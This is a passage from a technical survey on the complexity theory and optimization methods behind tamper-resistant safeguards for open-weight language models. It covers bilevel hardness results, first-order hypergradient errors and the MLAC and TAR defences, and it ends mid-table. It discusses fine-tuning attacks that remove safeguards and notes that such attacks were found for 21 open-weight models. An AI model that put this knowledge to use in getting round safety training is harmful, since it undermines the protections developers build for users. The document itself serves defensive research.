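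Uncertainty about the follower can make even a listed game hard. Suppose the leader might face any of ten types of follower, each with five actions, and knows only how likely each type is. There are 5^10 combinations of replies, or about 9.8 million, and the method above needs a linear program for each. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the leader's best strategy is NP-hard when the follower's type is uncertain. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check a proposed proof of a yes. A filled-in timetable, for example, is quick to check even if it took weeks to find. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm.

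The problem is hard because the leader must choose the probabilities with which to play each row. A leader who must commit to a single row can quickly work out each type's reply to that row separately and average the results. Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness result therefore does not carry over to a developer who publishes one set of weights, even if the developer does not know who will download it.

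### Linear problems

The simplest problems described by formulas are linear bilevel problems, in which both players have linear objectives and linear constraints. A single linear program is easy to solve, but nesting one inside another makes the problem much harder. Prokopyev and Ralphs (2024), in *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization*, give a small example. The leader picks x between 0 and 1, and the follower then picks the largest y that exceeds neither x nor 1 − x. The leader's payoff is x − 1.5y, which equals −0.5x for x up to 0.5 and 2.5x − 1.5 above that. The best choice is x = 1, where the payoff is 1, but x = 0 is also locally optimal because any small move away from it lowers the payoff. A leader who starts at x = 0.1 and changes x in small steps that each raise the payoff ends up at x = 0.

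The follower in this example penalizes intermediate values of x, so the leader wants x to be either 0 or 1. Combining many copies of the example shows that computing the best defence exactly is NP-hard. Suppose a leader can install each of 100 components to a degree between 0 and 1, but certain pairs clash, meaning their degrees can add up to at most 1. The payoff is the sum of 100 copies of the example, one for each component. A component installed to a degree of 0.5 or less contributes at most 0, and any other contributes at most 1. Two clashing components cannot both exceed 0.5, so the components above 0.5 are all compatible with each other, and the total payoff is at most their number. The leader can reach that number by installing those components fully and leaving out the rest. The best payoff is therefore the size of the largest set of compatible components. Finding that size is the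 maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard, and 100 components have about 10^30 subsets.

In this construction the follower can only lower the leader's payoff, so the problem is hard even when the two share no interests. Prokopyev and Ralphs credit Hansen, Jaumard and Savard (1992) with the general result that linear bilevel problems are NP-hard even in this minimax case, and remain NP-hard when all the numbers in them are small.

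Whether an optimum exists is a separate and much easier question. *Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026) classifies the difficulty of several tasks. The table covers problems in which every variable is bounded and the leader's constraints do not involve the follower's variables. It combines the paper's own results with others reported there and by Prokopyev and Ralphs.

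| Task in a linear bilevel problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a best commitment exists | polynomial time |
| Work out what a given commitment is worth | polynomial time |
| Decide whether some commitment is worth at least t | NP-complete |
| Decide whether a given commitment is locally optimal | coNP-hard |
| Find a point near any local optimum | NP-hard |

NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP. The class coNP contains the problems for which anyone can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is no. A better commitment nearby proves that a point is not locally optimal, but proving that a point is locally optimal requires ruling out every nearby alternative. This result about local optimality follows from work by Vicente, Savard and Júdice in 1994.

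That work left open the possibility that some local optimum is easy to find. Prokopyev and Ralphs ruled this out, unless P = NP, by proving that it is NP-hard even to find a point within distance cn of any local optimum, where n is the number of variables and c is any positive constant. They adapted a proof for quadratic problems. In that proof, the local optima lie either at the origin or on a distant boundary, depending on whether a graph has a large independent set, so knowing roughly where one lies is enough to determine whether the graph has such a set.

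The first row of the table changes if the leader's constraints involve the follower's variables. A defender who requires post-attack accuracy to stay below 30%, rather than just minimizing it, imposes such a constraint, because that accuracy depends on the attacker's move. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that, with constraints of this kind, deciding whether any permitted solution exists is NP-complete.

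### When even checking a defence is hard

The second row of the table is easy because the follower's reply to a given commitment can be found by solving one linear program. If the follower's problem is hard, computing a commitment's value is hard too. Suppose a defender sets 50 on-off switches, an attacker then sets 50 more, and a formula determines from all 100 whether the attack fails. Checking a proposed setting would take one evaluation of the formula if there were no attacker, but checking a single defence against every possible attack by brute force takes 2^50 evaluations, about 10^15, and there are 2^50 possible defences.

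The question "does a defence exist such that every attack fails?" has the form of a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. NP, the first level, has only "exists", and each further level adds an alternation between "exists" and "every". Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*, use this form for a wide range of problems in which opponents move in turn. Jeroslow (1985), in *The polynomial hierarchy and a simple model for competitive analysis*, proved that a linear problem with k players who move in sequence is at least as hard as any problem at level k − 1. For two players (a bilevel problem), this is level 1, or NP, rather than level 2, because the last player's linear program can be solved in polynomial time.

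Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) proved in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that bilevel problems are Σ₂ᵖ-hard even when both players' objectives are polynomials of degree at most five and all variables lie in a bounded box.

A defender with a perfect red team that instantly answers any question in NP, such as whether some attack on a given release achieves at least a certain level of harm, could solve a linear bilevel problem in polynomial time. Sugishita and Carvalho show that computing the exact best value is as hard as any task this red team would make solvable in polynomial time. For the polynomial problems of Bolte and colleagues, the same red team would not be enough, unless the upper levels of the hierarchy are no harder than the lower ones. The defender could find the worst attack on each candidate release but would still face a hard search among the candidates.

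### Smooth losses

The smooth losses used to train neural networks don't by themselves make the bilevel problem easier. Bolte and colleagues proved that, even with infinitely smooth objectives and no constraints, a bilevel problem can be as hard as minimizing almost any function, including functions with jumps. The jumps arise when the follower's best response changes abruptly.

*On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) repeats a classic example with one variable for each player. The leader picks x to minimize the loss x² + y², and the follower then picks y between 0 and 1 to minimize xy. If x is positive, the follower picks y = 0, and if x is negative, y = 1. At x = 0.01 the leader's loss is 0.0001, but at x = −0.01 it is 1.0001. A leader who starts at x = −0.5 and uses gradient descent moves towards 0, but the gradient shrinks towards zero as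 x approaches the jump. The gradient doesn't show that a slightly positive x would remove almost all the loss.

Strong convexity of the follower's loss prevents such jumps. It means that the loss curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point, and that point moves smoothly with the leader's choice. The hypergradient then has a definite formula:

hypergradient = direct effect of x on the leader's loss + (change in the follower's response per unit of x) × (effect of that response on the leader's loss)

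Computing it can still be expensive. Ji and Liang (2021), in *Lower Bounds and Accelerated Algorithms for Bilevel Optimization*, assume that the follower's loss has curvature of at least μy, and that the leader's loss, with the follower's response included, has curvature of at least μx. They prove that any method in a broad class based on gradients and second derivatives needs a number of evaluations of at least this order, ignoring logarithms:

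bilevel: 1 / (√μx × μy)

minimax: 1 / √(μx × μy)

The second line gives the amount of computation the best methods need for minimax problems with the same curvatures. With μx = 0.01 and μy = 0.0001, the bilevel formula gives 100,000 and the minimax formula 1,000. The defender's calculation can therefore take more computation when the attacker has goals of their own, such as saving money, than when the attacker only wants to do harm. Both figures are modest, but they assume that the leader's loss is also convex. Without that assumption, gradient methods are guaranteed to find only a stationary point, where the hypergradient is close to zero.

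Chen and colleagues also show what can go wrong when the follower's loss has a single lowest point but is very flat in some directions. Their example is a chain of variables, each pulled towards its neighbours, with only the first pulled away from zero. All the variables start at zero, so the follower's loss initially slopes only in the direction of the first variable. Each gradient step by the follower can move at most one more variable away from zero. The leader's loss depends only on the far half of the chain.

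Suppose the leader plans 100 updates, with 50 follower steps before each. Chen and colleagues then make the chain 10,000 variables long. The follower's 5,000 steps cannot get past the middle, so the leader's measured gradient is zero every time and x stays at 0. The leader's true loss there is 0.5, and x = −1 would reduce it to zero. This result applies to every method that leaves a variable at zero until some gradient for that variable is nonzero. Most known bilevel methods do this, including Arbel and Mairal's.

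A weaker condition than strong convexity, named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, avoids both kinds of failure:

(slope)² ≥ 2μ × (loss − lowest possible loss)

The follower's loss may then have many minima, but they must all be equally good, and the slope is zero only at those minima. If the condition holds for every choice the leader might make, and some smoothness conditions also hold, Chen and colleagues can find a point with a hypergradient below ε in about κ⁴/ε² gradient evaluations, again ignoring logarithms. The condition number κ is large when the follower's loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Ordinary gradient descent on a single loss also needs about 1/ε² evaluations, so the follower adds only the factor κ⁴. However, a tenfold increase in κ makes the bound 10,000 times larger.

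### Two opposed players

If the attacker wants only to cause harm and neither player's loss is convex, finding even a local solution is much harder than in ordinary training. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium, even an approximate one. By contrast, a leader's best commitment always exists under the mild conditions given earlier.

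Daskalakis and colleagues then considered the weaker goal of finding a point where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. If δ is small enough compared with ε, such a point always exists, but they showed that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that are certain to have a solution because of an argument about paths. Suppose an enormous set of nodes is joined into one-way paths, and a short program gives the next and previous node for any node. Given the start of one path, we know another endpoint exists because the path must end somewhere. The obvious way to find it is to follow the path, but with 100-bit labels there are about 10^30 nodes. Researchers know no polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems and doubt that one exists.

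Ordinary minimization avoids this difficulty because the loss measures progress. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and its curvature is at most 1. Whenever the slope exceeds 0.01, a gradient step of size 1 lowers the loss by at least 0.00005, so the slope must fall to 0.01 or below within 20,000 steps. With two opposed players, one player's progress undoes the other's. For example, suppose the payoff is xy, and the first player steps down its slope while the second steps up, both with a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from x = 1, y = 0, they spiral away from the solution at (0, 0), and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% with each step. Other methods solve this game easily, but no quantity like the loss is available for opposed players in general.

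The 2020 proof relied on joint constraints, which make one player's permitted choices depend on the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) gives a simpler proof that works even for payoffs that are linear in each player's choice, but this proof also needs joint constraints. A release game doesn't naturally have them, because the defender can choose any weights within some bounds and the attacker can add any change within a separate budget.

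Results from 2026 removed this restriction. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved PPAD-hardness when each variable ranges independently from 0 to 1. A few months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. An algorithm that can only evaluate the payoff and its gradient at chosen points may need a number of evaluations exponential in the number of variables, however much computing it does in between. Their theorem requires greater accuracy as the number of variables grows, so it doesn't rule out fast methods for a fixed, coarse accuracy.

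Bernasconi and colleagues consider points that satisfy a very weak condition. Every local minimax point, as Jin and colleagues define it, meets this condition, so finding a local minimax point is at least as hard. If the payoff is concave in the follower's choice, however, known methods find a suitable local solution in polynomial time. Every local optimum of the attacker's problem is then also a global optimum, so the leader can reliably compute the attacker's reply.

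*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is hard for CLS even when each player has a single variable between 0 and 1. CLS is the class of problems that are guaranteed a solution both by the argument about paths and by an argument about steady improvement. In practice, the low-dimensional case is much easier than this sounds. The paper's lower bound on the number of evaluations grows as 1/√ε, so an answer that is 100 times more accurate requires about ten times as many evaluations. This growth counts as exponential only because theorists compare the work with the number of digits in the answer.

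### What carries over to a released model

The favourable results do not cover fine-tuning a language model, because they assume a strongly convex loss, which has only one minimum. A neural network's loss has a great many minima. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs, so each way of reordering the units gives an equivalent minimum.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition allows for such copies, and Chen and colleagues point to its use in proofs that training neural networks converges. But if the harmful loss satisfies the condition with constant μ and its curvature is at most L, each step of gradient descent with learning rate 1/L removes at least a fraction μ/L of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one, from any starting point. As with the single quadratic weight, no choice of released weights would then delay the attacker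 for long. A lasting defence therefore requires a harmful loss that violates the condition or satisfies it only with a tiny μ, which removes or weakens the guarantee for the defender's own computation.

It is also unclear how far the negative theorems apply to real models. They are worst-case results, which means that no fast algorithm solves every problem in a class, but one may still solve the problem for a particular network. Bernasconi and Castiglioni build their hard payoffs from logic gates, in which a large gap between two variables represents 1 and a small gap represents 0. A loss computed from ordinary text may contain nothing similar. The release game is also more restricted. In its simplest version, harm depends only on the sum of the defender's weights and the attacker's change to them, whereas the hard payoffs let the two players' variables interact much more freely. The theorems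 do not establish whether the problem stays hard under this restriction.

Worst-case results can overstate how hard a problem is in practice. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex loss is intractable in general even with no attacker, as Bernasconi and colleagues note, but developers routinely train networks that work well without finding it. A defender may not need the best defence either. Prokopyev and Ralphs cite a proof that linear bilevel problems can be solved in polynomial time when the number of follower variables is fixed, and standard software can handle many others. The fixed-number result offers little help here, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model can change millions or billions of variables.

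The hardness results for two opposed players do not apply if the defender defends against only one fixed training run, as in the simplified game described earlier.

Certifying a defence is harder than refuting one, and this asymmetry carries over better than the theorems do. A tester can show that a safeguard fails with one attack that others can rerun, and Hossain and colleagues found such attacks for each of 21 open-weight models. To show that a safeguard holds, the tester must rule out every attack within the budget. This is feasible for a short list of attacks. For example, ten learning rates, five batch sizes, four datasets and two training methods make 400 runs. But an attacker who can pick any 100 training examples from a pool of 10,000 has more than 10^241 possible datasets, so testers need a mathematical argument to cover the ones they cannot try.

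## What is lost when the attack is approximated by a few simulated steps?

The outer loop gradually improves the released weights. Each update requires the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the defender's objective, taking the attacker's response into account. Defenders compute it for a short simulated attack and often simplify the calculation as well.

Most of the relevant theory comes from meta-learning, in which a researcher trains a model's starting weights so that a few steps of further training on a new task work well. A defender uses the same mathematics to look for starting weights from which harmful training works badly.

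### The chain rule through an attack

Let θ₀ be the released weights and θₖ the weights after k steps of gradient descent on the harmful loss, with learning rate η and K steps in all. (K now counts steps and no longer stands for lost usefulness.) Suppose the defender nudges θₖ slightly. The nudge carries over to θₖ₊₁, but it also changes the gradient, by the Hessian times the nudge. One step therefore multiplies the nudge by the matrix I − η × Hessian(θₖ), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Over the whole attack these matrices multiply together:

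J = (I − η × Hessian(θ_K₋₁)) × … × (I − η × Hessian(θ₀))

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, gives the change in the attacked weights per unit of change in the released ones. The defender's objective is the harm after the attack plus μ times the usefulness lost at release, so its slope has two parts:

hypergradient = Jᵀ × (slope of harm at θ_K) + μ × (slope of lost usefulness at θ₀)

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Standard software computes both slopes easily, so J is the hard part. For a model with eight billion weights, J has 6.4 × 10^19 entries. Practical methods compute only its product with a single vector and never write out J itself.

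### Differentiating through every step

The direct method runs the simulated attack, stores the weights at each step, and then works backwards from the last step to the first, multiplying the current vector by I − η × Hessian at each one. This needs only the product of the Hessian with that vector, which takes a small constant multiple of the computation needed for one gradient. The resulting gradient is exact for the simulated run. The loss must have second derivatives and the attack's steps must be differentiable, but the loss need not be convex.

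The main obstacle to simulating more steps is memory, which grows in proportion to the number of steps, K. In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019), an image network with only four layers filled a 12 GB graphics card after about 16 steps. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take 16 GB, so storing a copy for each of 64 steps takes about a terabyte, not counting the intermediate values each gradient computation needs.

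Recomputation can reduce this memory use. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a variant that stores only every √K-th set of weights and reruns the steps in between. Memory then grows with √K, while the time roughly doubles. For 64 steps, that means eight stored copies, or 128 GB, plus memory for the steps being recomputed. Henderson and colleagues instead kept memory use down by testing their defence on BERT-tiny, a very small language model.

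### Differentiating at the attacker's optimum

If the attacker trains until nothing more can be gained, the defender can ignore the path and differentiate the end point alone. This requires an end point that still depends on θ₀. Rajeswaran and colleagues ensure this with a penalty that ties the follower to the starting weights:

attacker minimizes over φ: harmful loss(φ) + (ρ/2) × ‖φ − θ₀‖²

Here φ is the attacker's final weights and ρ is the strength of the tie. At the optimum the total slope is zero, so the gradient of the harmful loss plus ρ(φ − θ₀) equals zero. If θ₀ changes slightly, φ must change so that this equation still holds, which gives

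J = (I + Hessian(φ)/ρ)⁻¹

For a single weight with curvature L, a unit change in the released weight moves the attacked weight by ρ/(ρ + L). With L = 10 and ρ = 1, that is 1/11, or about 0.09. The defender's influence on the attacked weight goes to zero as ρ goes to zero.

Rajeswaran and colleagues avoid inverting the matrix by approximately solving the corresponding linear equations with a standard iterative method, which needs one Hessian product per iteration. Five iterations were enough in their experiments. The method needs at most twice the memory of a single gradient, however long the attack is, and the simulated attacker may use any optimizer. Their error bound assumes that the tied loss is strongly convex, that its Hessian changes gradually, and that the simulated attacker gets close to the optimum. A large enough ρ can make the tied loss strongly convex.

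A real attacker has no reason to stay near the released weights, though, and an attacker tied to them isn't equivalent to one who stops early. For example, if two weights have curvatures 10 and 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01, then after 64 ordinary steps the attacked weights retain 0.12% and 94% of a change in the released ones. Setting ρ to 0.0118 reproduces the 0.12%, but gives about 11% for the second weight instead of 94%. The method also ignores the attack's speed, because J depends only on where the attack ends, so it wouldn't reward a defence for slowing the attacker's training.

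### Treating the attack as a constant shift

The cheapest method is to compute the simulated attack's total change to the weights and then treat that change as a constant:

θ_K = θ₀ + shift

If the shift doesn't depend on θ₀, J is the identity matrix, so the defender evaluates the slope of harm at the attacked weights and applies it to the released ones. This first-order method needs no Hessian and no stored path. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* uses it for TAR, on the grounds that differentiating through the attack may not be feasible. The experiments ran an eight-billion-weight model on eight graphics cards with 640 GB of memory in total, less than the terabyte needed to store 64 copies of the weights.

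| Method | Memory | Work per defender's update | When it is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | grows with K, or with √K if steps are rerun | K gradients and K Hessian products | exact for the simulated run |
| Attacker's optimum | about two gradients' worth, for any K | the simulated attack and a few Hessian products | strongly convex tied loss, attack nearly complete |
| First-order | one gradient's worth, for any K | K gradients | few steps, each small relative to 1/L |

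Even the first-order method takes time proportional to K, because each of the defender's updates requires a new simulated attack. With 750 updates and 64 simulated steps for each, as in TAR, the simulation takes 48,000 training steps. A defender could separately simulate attacks of every length from 1 to 64, but this would take 2,080 steps per update. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* instead treats the points along a single 64-step run as attacks of different lengths, which takes only 64 steps per update but makes the attacks less varied.

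### An error of 850 times

The size of the first-order error is easy to calculate for a single weight with a quadratic loss. Every factor in J is then 1 − ηL, so the true sensitivity after K steps is

J = (1 − ηL)^K

With ηL = 0.1 and K = 64, this is about 0.0012, so if the defender moves the released weight by one unit, the attacked weight moves by about a thousandth of a unit. The first-order method sets this figure to 1, which is roughly 850 times too large.

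If the defender cared only about harm and the error were the same in every direction, it would not matter much, because the defender's steps would have the wrong length but the right direction. But the defender also weighs harm against usefulness. Suppose that raising the attacked weight by one unit lowers harm by 1, while raising the released weight by one unit lowers usefulness by 0.01. The first-order calculation gives a net gain of 0.99 for each unit the released weight is raised, so the defender would keep raising it. In fact each unit lowers harm by only 0.0012, which makes the objective worse by 0.0088.

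The first-order method can also underestimate sensitivity. If the loss curves downwards along some direction, as it does on a ridge between two valleys, a nudge in that direction grows with each step. With ηL = −0.1, each step multiplies the nudge by 1.1, so over 64 steps it grows by a factor of about 450 if the curvature stays the same. The first-order method still treats the sensitivity as 1. A defender who relies on it will therefore underrate the directions in which a small change to the released weights could decide which valley the attacker ends up in. These are among the few directions in which a defence could last.

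The sign can also be wrong. When η lies between 1/L and 2/L, the factor 1 − ηL is negative, so the true sensitivity is negative after an odd number of steps.

### A wrong direction

With more than one weight, the first-order update can point in the wrong direction even if only harm matters. Suppose the two weights from before, with curvatures 10 and 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, both start one unit from the attacker's optimum. The defender wants the attacker's loss to be as high as possible after 32 steps.

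| | Steep weight (curvature 10) | Flat weight (curvature 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss after the attack | 0.343 | 0.097 |
| True sensitivity to the released weight | 0.034 | 0.969 |
| True hypergradient (the product of the two) | 0.012 | 0.094 |

The first-order method uses the top row, so the defender moves the steep weight about 3.5 times as far as the flat one. The true hypergradient would move the flat weight about eight times as far as the steep one. The two updates are 67 degrees apart, and changing the step length cannot fix that. Most of the first-order update changes a weight that the attacker will quickly correct.

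Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, analyzed how this affects a whole search. They assume smooth losses whose Hessians change gradually, but not convexity, and study the search for starting weights that will be adapted to each of several tasks with one small training step. With the full gradient and enough data, the search can make the slope of its objective arbitrarily small. With the first-order method, they can guarantee only a slope of order ησL, where σ measures how much the tasks' gradients differ. Larger batches of data do not lower this bound, but it becomes negligible if the training step is small enough or the tasks are similar.

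An example with two tasks and a single weight shows that the floor comes from the method, not just from a weakness in the proof. Suppose one task has its optimum at 0 with curvature 1, the other has its optimum at 1 with curvature 8, and η = 0.1. One step removes 80% of the distance to the second task's optimum but only 10% of the distance to the first's. The best starting point is therefore fairly close to the first task's optimum, at 0.28. Fallah and colleagues' formula for the first-order method gives 0.64, even with exact gradients.

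With only one task, the two methods would give the same answer in this example, because multiplying a nonzero slope by a nonzero J cannot make it zero. The error appears when the search must balance objectives with different sensitivities. A defence always has at least two such objectives, since usefulness depends directly on the released weights while harm depends on them through the attack.

Their bound for the first-order method also requires η to be at most 1/(10L). A single step of that size has a sensitivity between 0.9 and 1.1 in every direction, so the floor remains even when the shortcut is nearly right. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) also finds that, for agents that train together without pooling their data, the sampling error shrinks as the number of simulated runs grows, but the error from leaving out the Hessian stays the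 same even with infinitely many runs.

As a compromise, Fallah and colleagues also propose estimating the Hessian product from the difference between two gradients, taken at points slightly to either side of the current weights. This restores the full method's guarantee without computing second derivatives. Their proof covers one training step. Extending the method to 64 steps would require such an estimate at every step, so the weights along the training path would have to be stored or recomputed.

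### Looking only a few steps ahead

Even an exact hypergradient accounts only for the simulated attack. Suppose the defender can move just one of the two weights, by one unit from the attacker's optimum. Moving the steep weight raises the attacker's initial loss to 5, while moving the flat one raises it to only 0.05. After ten steps the losses are 0.61 and 0.049, so a defender who simulates ten steps will choose the steep weight. But that choice hinders only the early part of the attack. After about 22 steps the flat weight gives the higher loss, and by step 64 the loss from the steep weight is below 0.00001, while the loss from the flat weight is still 0.044. A defender who simulated 64 steps would therefore choose the flat weight, although an attack of 5,000 steps would bring that loss close to zero too.

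Simulating more steps doesn't fully solve the problem if the defender averages the loss over the whole run. Summed over 64 steps, the steep weight contributes about 21 and the flat one about 3, so the early steps still determine the defender's choice. This may help explain a result in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, where maximizing the attacker's own loss raised it only in the first few simulated steps.

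Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied a related problem in the choice of learning rates. Their test problem had 1,000 directions of very different curvature and noisy gradients. Choosing the best learning rate for each next step gave a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, while a schedule tuned for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. Quickly lowering the learning rate damps the noise in the steep directions, which reduces the loss immediately, but it stops progress in the flat ones. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the schedule tuned for 100 steps left the training loss at step 20,000 more than a thousand times higher than the schedule tuned for 20,000 steps did.

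The bias in Wu and colleagues' problem arises only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. If either is missing, looking one step ahead is optimal. They study someone who wants training to succeed, so their figures apply to a defender only by analogy. They also note that the bias does no harm when the real training run is as short as the simulated one. In ordinary meta-learning, the researcher can often make the real run that short, but in an attack, the attacker decides how long to train.

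A defender can save memory by simulating a long attack but differentiating through only its last few steps. Shaban and colleagues analysed this method, called truncated backpropagation. If the follower's loss is strongly convex and η is at most 1/L, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps kept. If strong convexity holds only near the end of the run, their bound on the error also doubles with every step left out, because the earlier steps may amplify a change. In one test, half the training labels were wrong, and the outer loop learned how much weight to give each example. Keeping the last 5 of 100 steps gave an accuracy of 88.05%, compared with 88.33% for all 100, and ran about twice as fast.

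Truncation works in that test because the leader's choice enters every step directly, through the weight given to each example. Released weights enter only once, as the starting point of the attack. In Shaban and colleagues' formula, the hypergradient is a sum with one term for each point at which the leader's choice enters. For released weights, only the starting term is nonzero, and truncation drops it. The defender would therefore calculate zero influence on harm, however many of the last steps the calculation kept. This is consistent with the error bound, because under strong convexity the true influence after a long attack is also close to zero. The penalty used by Rajeswaran and colleagues would make truncation workable by bringing θ₀ into every step, but only against an attacker whose weights are kept close to the released ones.

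### What an inexact gradient can still do

A defence trained with the first-order method may still work. A small enough update lowers the objective whenever it points less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. The first-order update in the two-weight example is 67 degrees off, so it still makes the attack harder, though inefficiently. For harm alone, the same holds for any quadratic loss with positive curvatures when η is below 1/L, because every sensitivity is then positive and the update never moves a weight the wrong way.

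The first-order method also retains some information about the attack because it measures harm at the attacked weights. In the example, 32 steps of training had already reduced the slope for the steep weight from 10 to 0.343. The method is also nearly correct in sufficiently flat directions. Where ηL is between zero and 0.0016, the true sensitivity is still above 0.9 after 64 steps. How much the method loses on a real network therefore depends on how many of the directions that matter for harm are steeper than that or curve downwards.

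In ordinary meta-learning experiments, the first-order method can lose little accuracy compared with the full method. Rajeswaran and colleagues list published results for networks that learn to recognize handwritten characters from one example of each. With five characters to tell apart, the full method scored 98.7% and the first-order method 98.3%. With twenty, the scores were 95.8% and 89.4%. On a harder set of photographs, they were 48.7% and 48.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. In a small numerical problem, Fallah and colleagues found that the first-order method matched the other methods when the tasks were similar and did worse when they were not.

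These results are encouraging, but they come from searches for starting weights close to each task's optimum. A defender wants weights from which the attacker's optimum is hard to reach, and such weights may lie where the curvature is negative or changes quickly along the path. The identity matrix could be a much worse substitute for J there.

A defender can test the finished model without computing a hypergradient, by running an attack on it and measuring the harm. If post-attack accuracy stays low, the defence works against that attack, even if a crude gradient produced it. The approximation matters more when the search for a defence stalls, because a first-order search can stop at weights that a small change would still improve. Its failure to find a better defence is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

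## How do meta-learned defences work, and what did their authors find?

Meta-learned defences for language models began with meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), the algorithm that Henderson and colleagues presented alongside their definition of the defender's aim.

### MLAC and its simulated attacker

MLAC treats a model as a feature extractor, which turns text into a list of numbers called features, and a head, a small final layer that turns those features into a prediction. The defender wants features that work for a desired task but that nobody can adapt to a harmful one.

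In the inner loop, a simulated attacker attaches a head for the harmful task and fine-tunes the model for K steps. In the outer loop, the defender changes the released weights to reduce

desired loss − average harmful loss over the K attacked models

The average runs over every step of the attack, so the defender gains by keeping the harmful loss high throughout.

The outer loop also improves the attacker by adjusting its starting head and learning rate to lower the harmful loss. If the learning rate were fixed, the defender could appear to succeed just by raising the curvature until that rate was too large. Suppose a model has a single weight with curvature L = 10, and the attacker always uses η = 0.05. If the defender raises L to 50, ηL becomes 2.5 and the attack diverges, but an attacker who lowers η to 0.02 reaches the optimum in one step. Training the learning rate along with the defence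 makes this kind of false success less likely.

A calibration step closes another loophole. When the harmful task is a choice between two labels, the defender can drive the loss very high by making the model give the wrong label every time. Such a model still contains all the information, because anyone can swap the labels back. Before measuring the harmful loss, Henderson and colleagues multiply the model's output scores by a small matrix. They choose its entries (between −1 and 1) to fit the correct labels as well as possible, so the defender gains nothing by swapping labels.

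### Blocking one task in a very small model

The experiment used short professional biographies, each labelled with the person's occupation and gender. The desired task was to identify the occupation, and the harmful task was to identify the gender. Henderson and colleagues first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". With the original pronouns, even a randomly initialized model learned the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for the defence to remove.

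They trained BERT-tiny with MLAC for 50,000 outer steps, then attacked it with a search of 50 fine-tuning trials that varied the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze. They repeated the search six times with different seeds and subsets of the data. The attacker had few training examples but could tune these settings on the whole evaluation set, which a real attacker would not have.

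Even so, the attacked model identified gender about as well as a randomly initialized one at every amount of data tested. The data advantage was close to zero, which was Henderson and colleagues' ideal. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. An older method, which removes the information from the current features without simulating fine-tuning, made no visible difference after the attack. Calibration helped modestly. The blocked model also kept its accuracy on occupations and learned that task from few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, though MLAC had already trained it on occupations.

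The jump from 16 steps to 1,000 is less surprising given that the attacker had little data, since going over the same few examples for longer adds no information about the task. Henderson and colleagues measured how much extra data an attacker needs because of the defence, and left the extra computation to later work. They also needed to preserve only one ability, whereas a general language model has to remain good at almost everything except the restricted subject.

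### TAR, one update at a time

TAR applies the same idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights. Before any simulated attack, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* uses random mapping, which gives each word fragment a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its internal activations on dangerous text point along those vectors. At the same time, the developer trains the model on harmless text to preserve its other abilities.

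Each update of the outer loop then has four steps:

1. The developer picks a simulated attacker at random and fine-tunes a copy of the current model for 64 steps.
2. At points along that run, for instance every fourth step, the developer measures a tamper-resistance loss on dangerous text that the attacker has not trained on, and adds up its gradients.
3. On harmless text, the developer computes the gradient of a retain loss at the unattacked weights.
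4. The developer applies both gradients to the unattacked weights:

new θ = θ − η × (w × tamper-resistance gradient + retain gradient)

The retain loss is the usual language-model loss plus a penalty for moving the model's activations on harmless text away from their values before this stage of training. The weight w sets how much importance the defender gives to attacks, and is 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security. The update is first-order, so it has the error described in the previous section.

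For biosecurity there are six simulated attackers, one for each combination of three data choices and two learning rates. Two of the data choices are collections of biology text, and the third starts the run on harmless text and switches to biology partway through.

### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's own loss

MLAC uses the obvious tamper-resistance loss, the negative of the attacker's loss. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the attacker's loss only in the first few simulated steps. TAR instead maximizes entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. During training with this loss, the attacker eventually made no progress at any point in the simulated attack.

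A vocabulary of four words shows how entropy differs from the attacker's loss, which is called cross-entropy.

| Model's prediction | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
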